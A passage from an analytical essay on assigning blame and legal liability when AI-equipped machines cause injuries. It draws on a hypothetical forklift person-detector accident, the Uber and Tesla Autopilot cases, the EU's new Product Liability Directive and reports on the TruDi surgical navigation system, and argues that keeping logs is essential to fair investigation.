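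Discipline tends to come first and needs the least evidence. It is also the only one of the four in which the decision-maker may have contributed to the accident. An employer that dismisses the driver before anyone has read the truck's memory has already settled on a cause and has a reason not to look for others, such as a dimly lit aisle or a skipped briefing.

The law on safety at work is less favourable to that employer. The EU's 1989 directive gives workers duties of their own, but these do not affect the principle that the employer is responsible. In Great Britain, a breach of the general duties in the 1974 Act is a crime, and prosecutors can charge an employer, a supplier or a worker who failed to take reasonable care. The government has confirmed, in a parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament, that suppliers' duties cover AI software. The Act prescribes no particular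 tests, so suppliers must devise tests good enough to show their product is safe. After the accident, a prosecutor could therefore ask whether this supplier ever tested its product with a crouching person.

Many countries pay injured workers from compulsory accident insurance, whoever was at fault, and in return largely bar them from suing their employer. This makes workers more likely to sue the machine maker. The insurer can often take over the worker's claim, which gives it a reason to pay for a proper technical investigation.

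### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that in a highly automated system the human nearest to a failure may absorb the blame and so protect the technology, even if that person had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, both of which involved older automation.

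This result can arise unintentionally, depending on which evidence survives. Suppose that in 100 forklift accidents, the driver made a mistake in 70 and the detector or its installation was at fault in 80, including 50 in which the driver also made a mistake. Witnesses and phone records reveal 90 per cent of the drivers' mistakes, but without logs, investigators find only a quarter of the detector and installation faults. The statistics will then include 63 accidents with driver error and 20 with detector or installation faults, and a reasonable reader will conclude that the drivers are the main problem.

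Responsibility is harder to assign when the operator really was careless. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose only job was to watch and take over if needed, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB included this distraction in its finding of probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to address their complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

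Elish's idea fits this case only in part. The driver was rightly blamed, having had the time and the duty to act, but the company deserved blame too. A company that pays people to watch a car that nearly always drives itself should expect some of them to stop watching. The operator's carelessness therefore doesn't refute Elish's idea, but it does show that the idea can't serve as a general excuse for operators.

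Safety specialists judge the operator's part in an accident with a substitution test, in which they ask whether a careful colleague in the same seat would have prevented it. A careful colleague would very probably have prevented the Uber accident. Many careful colleagues would have failed in the forklift driver's place, with half a second to start reacting to a man crouching beside a pallet.

### Benavides v. Tesla

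In August 2025, a Florida jury had to divide the blame for a crash between a careless driver and a manufacturer. The case involved a car with driver assistance, not industrial equipment. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

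The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The verdict was the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by defence lawyers.

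Jurors do not publish their reasons, so only the arguments they heard are on record. The families claimed that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers. Their lawyer argued that Tesla had built Autopilot for motorways but let people use it elsewhere. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the lawyer also argued the name misled people. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that he had accepted responsibility from the first day.

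The families' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not thought the data existed. Without those data, the jury would have known much less about what the car did, though it would still have had a clear account of the dropped phone.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla's appeal was still pending in the summer. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company cannot deserve punishment on this scale when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises a broader objection from business groups, that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek reports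 that a Florida bill to limit the liability of such manufacturers died in committee in March, but its sponsor can bring it back.

The first objection is a good argument against the $200 million in punitive damages, but a weak one against assigning 33 per cent of the fault to the manufacturer, because a driver can carry most of the fault while the manufacturer carries some. The appeal court could remove the punitive damages and keep the division of fault, which is the part of the verdict that matters most to operators.

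### Europe's new product liability rules

European law will handle a careless third party differently. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they were negligent. It does not let a manufacturer pay less because somebody else also contributed. In the Benavides case, such a rule would have made Tesla liable to the families for the whole $129 million, and Tesla could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him. (European courts usually award far less for an injury, and the directive provides for no punitive damages.)

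In the warehouse, the driver is the third party. If the detector was defective, the truck maker can't reduce what it owes the worker by proving that the driver was on the phone. It can only argue that the driver's phone use was the sole cause of the injury. The court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, for instance if the worker had crouched in a marked truck lane, or if the careless driver was the one hurt.

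The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date one day earlier than in the original text. Trucks already in use stay under the 1985 directive.

Under the directive, software is now a product whether it comes inside the truck, as a download or from a distant server, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. The worker could claim the full amount from any one of the truck maker, the camera supplier or the model developer. A supplier is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the finished truck, such as a badly placed camera. A truck maker may agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from a small software firm, but no contract can limit either company's liability to the worker. Only people can claim, not companies, and the directive excludes property used solely for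 business, so it covers the operator's burns but not a ruined batch of chemicals.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Three parts of this test apply well to person detectors. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, the court has to consider its failure to do so. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so "the system may not detect all persons" is a poor defence. Foreseeable use includes a machine user's lapse of concentration, which comes close to making Elish's argument law, since a truck maker has to expect that some drivers will look away.

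A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can no longer do so if the cause was software under its control, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour as it learns also stays liable for that behaviour. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to maintain about a failure that a short test with a crouching dummy would reveal.

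The rules leave a gap for old machines because the right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, and an ordinary update does not restart that period. If a truck maker installs a worse AI model in year nine and the accident happens in year eleven, the claim over the truck has expired.

### Evidence and presumptions

The worker still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in two ways. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that people can understand, while protecting trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if:

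- the maker fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, including a rule that it must keep logs
- it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use

If technical complexity still makes the case too difficult to prove, the worker needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as an example of such complexity. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions.

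A truck maker could fairly object that all detectors miss some people, and that a court might treat any miss as a likely defect. The dummy test reasonably answers this objection, because the worker's case is weaker if the truck stops for the dummy in 19 out of 20 runs than if it stops in six.

This help has limits in a warehouse. The disclosure rules bind only the parties to the lawsuit, and the employer is usually not one of them, so national law decides whether the worker can get the truck's data from his employer. The presumption about missing logs applies only if some law required those logs, and the law may not have required a fixed detector to record anything about its decisions. Delay can also defeat a claim, because the worker has three years to sue but a maker may delete decision data after one. A lawyer who writes to the maker in the first month is therefore much more likely to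 get that data than one who writes in the fourteenth.

### Four days before the deadline

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer survey, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its act in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

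The delay could leave an injured worker much worse off. A directive binds governments, and a worker cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Until Austria implements the directive, an Austrian court can only interpret existing Austrian law as closely in line with it as that law's wording allows.

National laws will also differ slightly, although the directive is meant to prevent this. Germany generally lets manufacturers argue in their defence that a defect was undiscoverable, but Finland does not. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden propose softer wording for how difficult a case must be before the presumptions apply, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

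All this concerns defective products. A worker claiming against a company that used a sound product badly must rely on ordinary national fault rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules.

### TruDi: reports, allegations and causes

Presumptions exist because causes can be very hard to establish, as a case from surgery illustrates. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on sale for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described what followed. The figures here are those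 that Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026) took from it:

| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Reported to the US regulator before the AI | Seven malfunctions and one injury, unconfirmed |
| Reported after the AI | At least 100 malfunctions and adverse events; at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025 |
| Alleged in court | Two patients who had strokes say in separate Texas lawsuits that the AI contributed to their injuries |
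| Disputed | Acclarent and Integra LifeSciences, which bought it in 2024, deny that the device caused the injuries |
| Established | No public finding that the AI caused any injury |

Reports involving TruDi rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, or roughly nine times as many per year. These counts don't include the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation did not change. Publicity about AI may also have made hospitals more willing to report, and a software release that adds AI often changes other things as well. Reuters notes that such reports can be incomplete and are not meant to determine causes.

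Integra says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. That is fair, but it is not evidence that the AI was safe, and a ninefold rise is a good reason to investigate. Investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, the software version used in each, and a log of where the screen showed the instrument, which they could compare with scans of the injury.

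People outside a lawsuit may hold some of the evidence. In one of the Texas cases, over an operation in June 2022, the patient's lawyers asked the court in January 2025 to make a doctor who was not part of the lawsuit hand over material, according to a filing cited by the AI Incident Database (2026). Without a log, a surgeon who followed a wrong position on the screen cannot show this, and the error will look like a slip of the hand.

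### The warehouse again, with one record missing at a time

The forklift driver is in a similar position. Suppose the detector really did fail, and one of the six records is gone:

| Missing record | What nobody can then show | Where blame is likely to move |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Whether the lens was dirty or the model failed | From the model developer to the employer, which cleans the lens |
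| Model version and threshold | Whether the truck ran the version that the maker tested | From the maker to the employer, for a missed update |
| Model outputs | Whether the model missed the worker or the brake signal got lost | Between the developer and the installer, with no way to settle it |
| Active mode | Whether automatic braking was on | To the driver, who could have switched it off |
| Displayed warnings | Whether the driver got any warning | To the driver, who "must have ignored it" |
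| Driver's actions | When the driver braked | To the driver, or away from one who was truly careless |

Half of the gaps put the driver at risk, and the driver controls none of the records. The product liability presumptions can shift some blame back to the maker in the worker's lawsuit, but they don't help the driver in a disciplinary hearing. Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes could compare each stabilizer movement with the pilots' responses because the flight recorders captured both. A forklift driver will have similar evidence only if whoever ordered the truck chose the data export option.

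Now suppose all six records survive. The images are sharp. The model scored the worker between 0.31 and 0.44, below the 0.5 threshold, in all 12 images before the braking point. Automatic braking was on and the display showed no warning. The driver was looking at the truck's own terminal, because the warehouse software prompts drivers to confirm the next order while they are moving.

On this evidence, the worker has a strong claim against the truck maker, especially if the dummy test confirms that the detector missed the worker. The employer should answer for using a terminal that makes drivers look away from the aisle. The driver looked away briefly because the job required it, and should perhaps be spoken to but not dismissed. The supervisor's explanation, "driver not looking", was accurate, but if the investigation had stopped there, both the detector and the terminal would have stayed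 in service.
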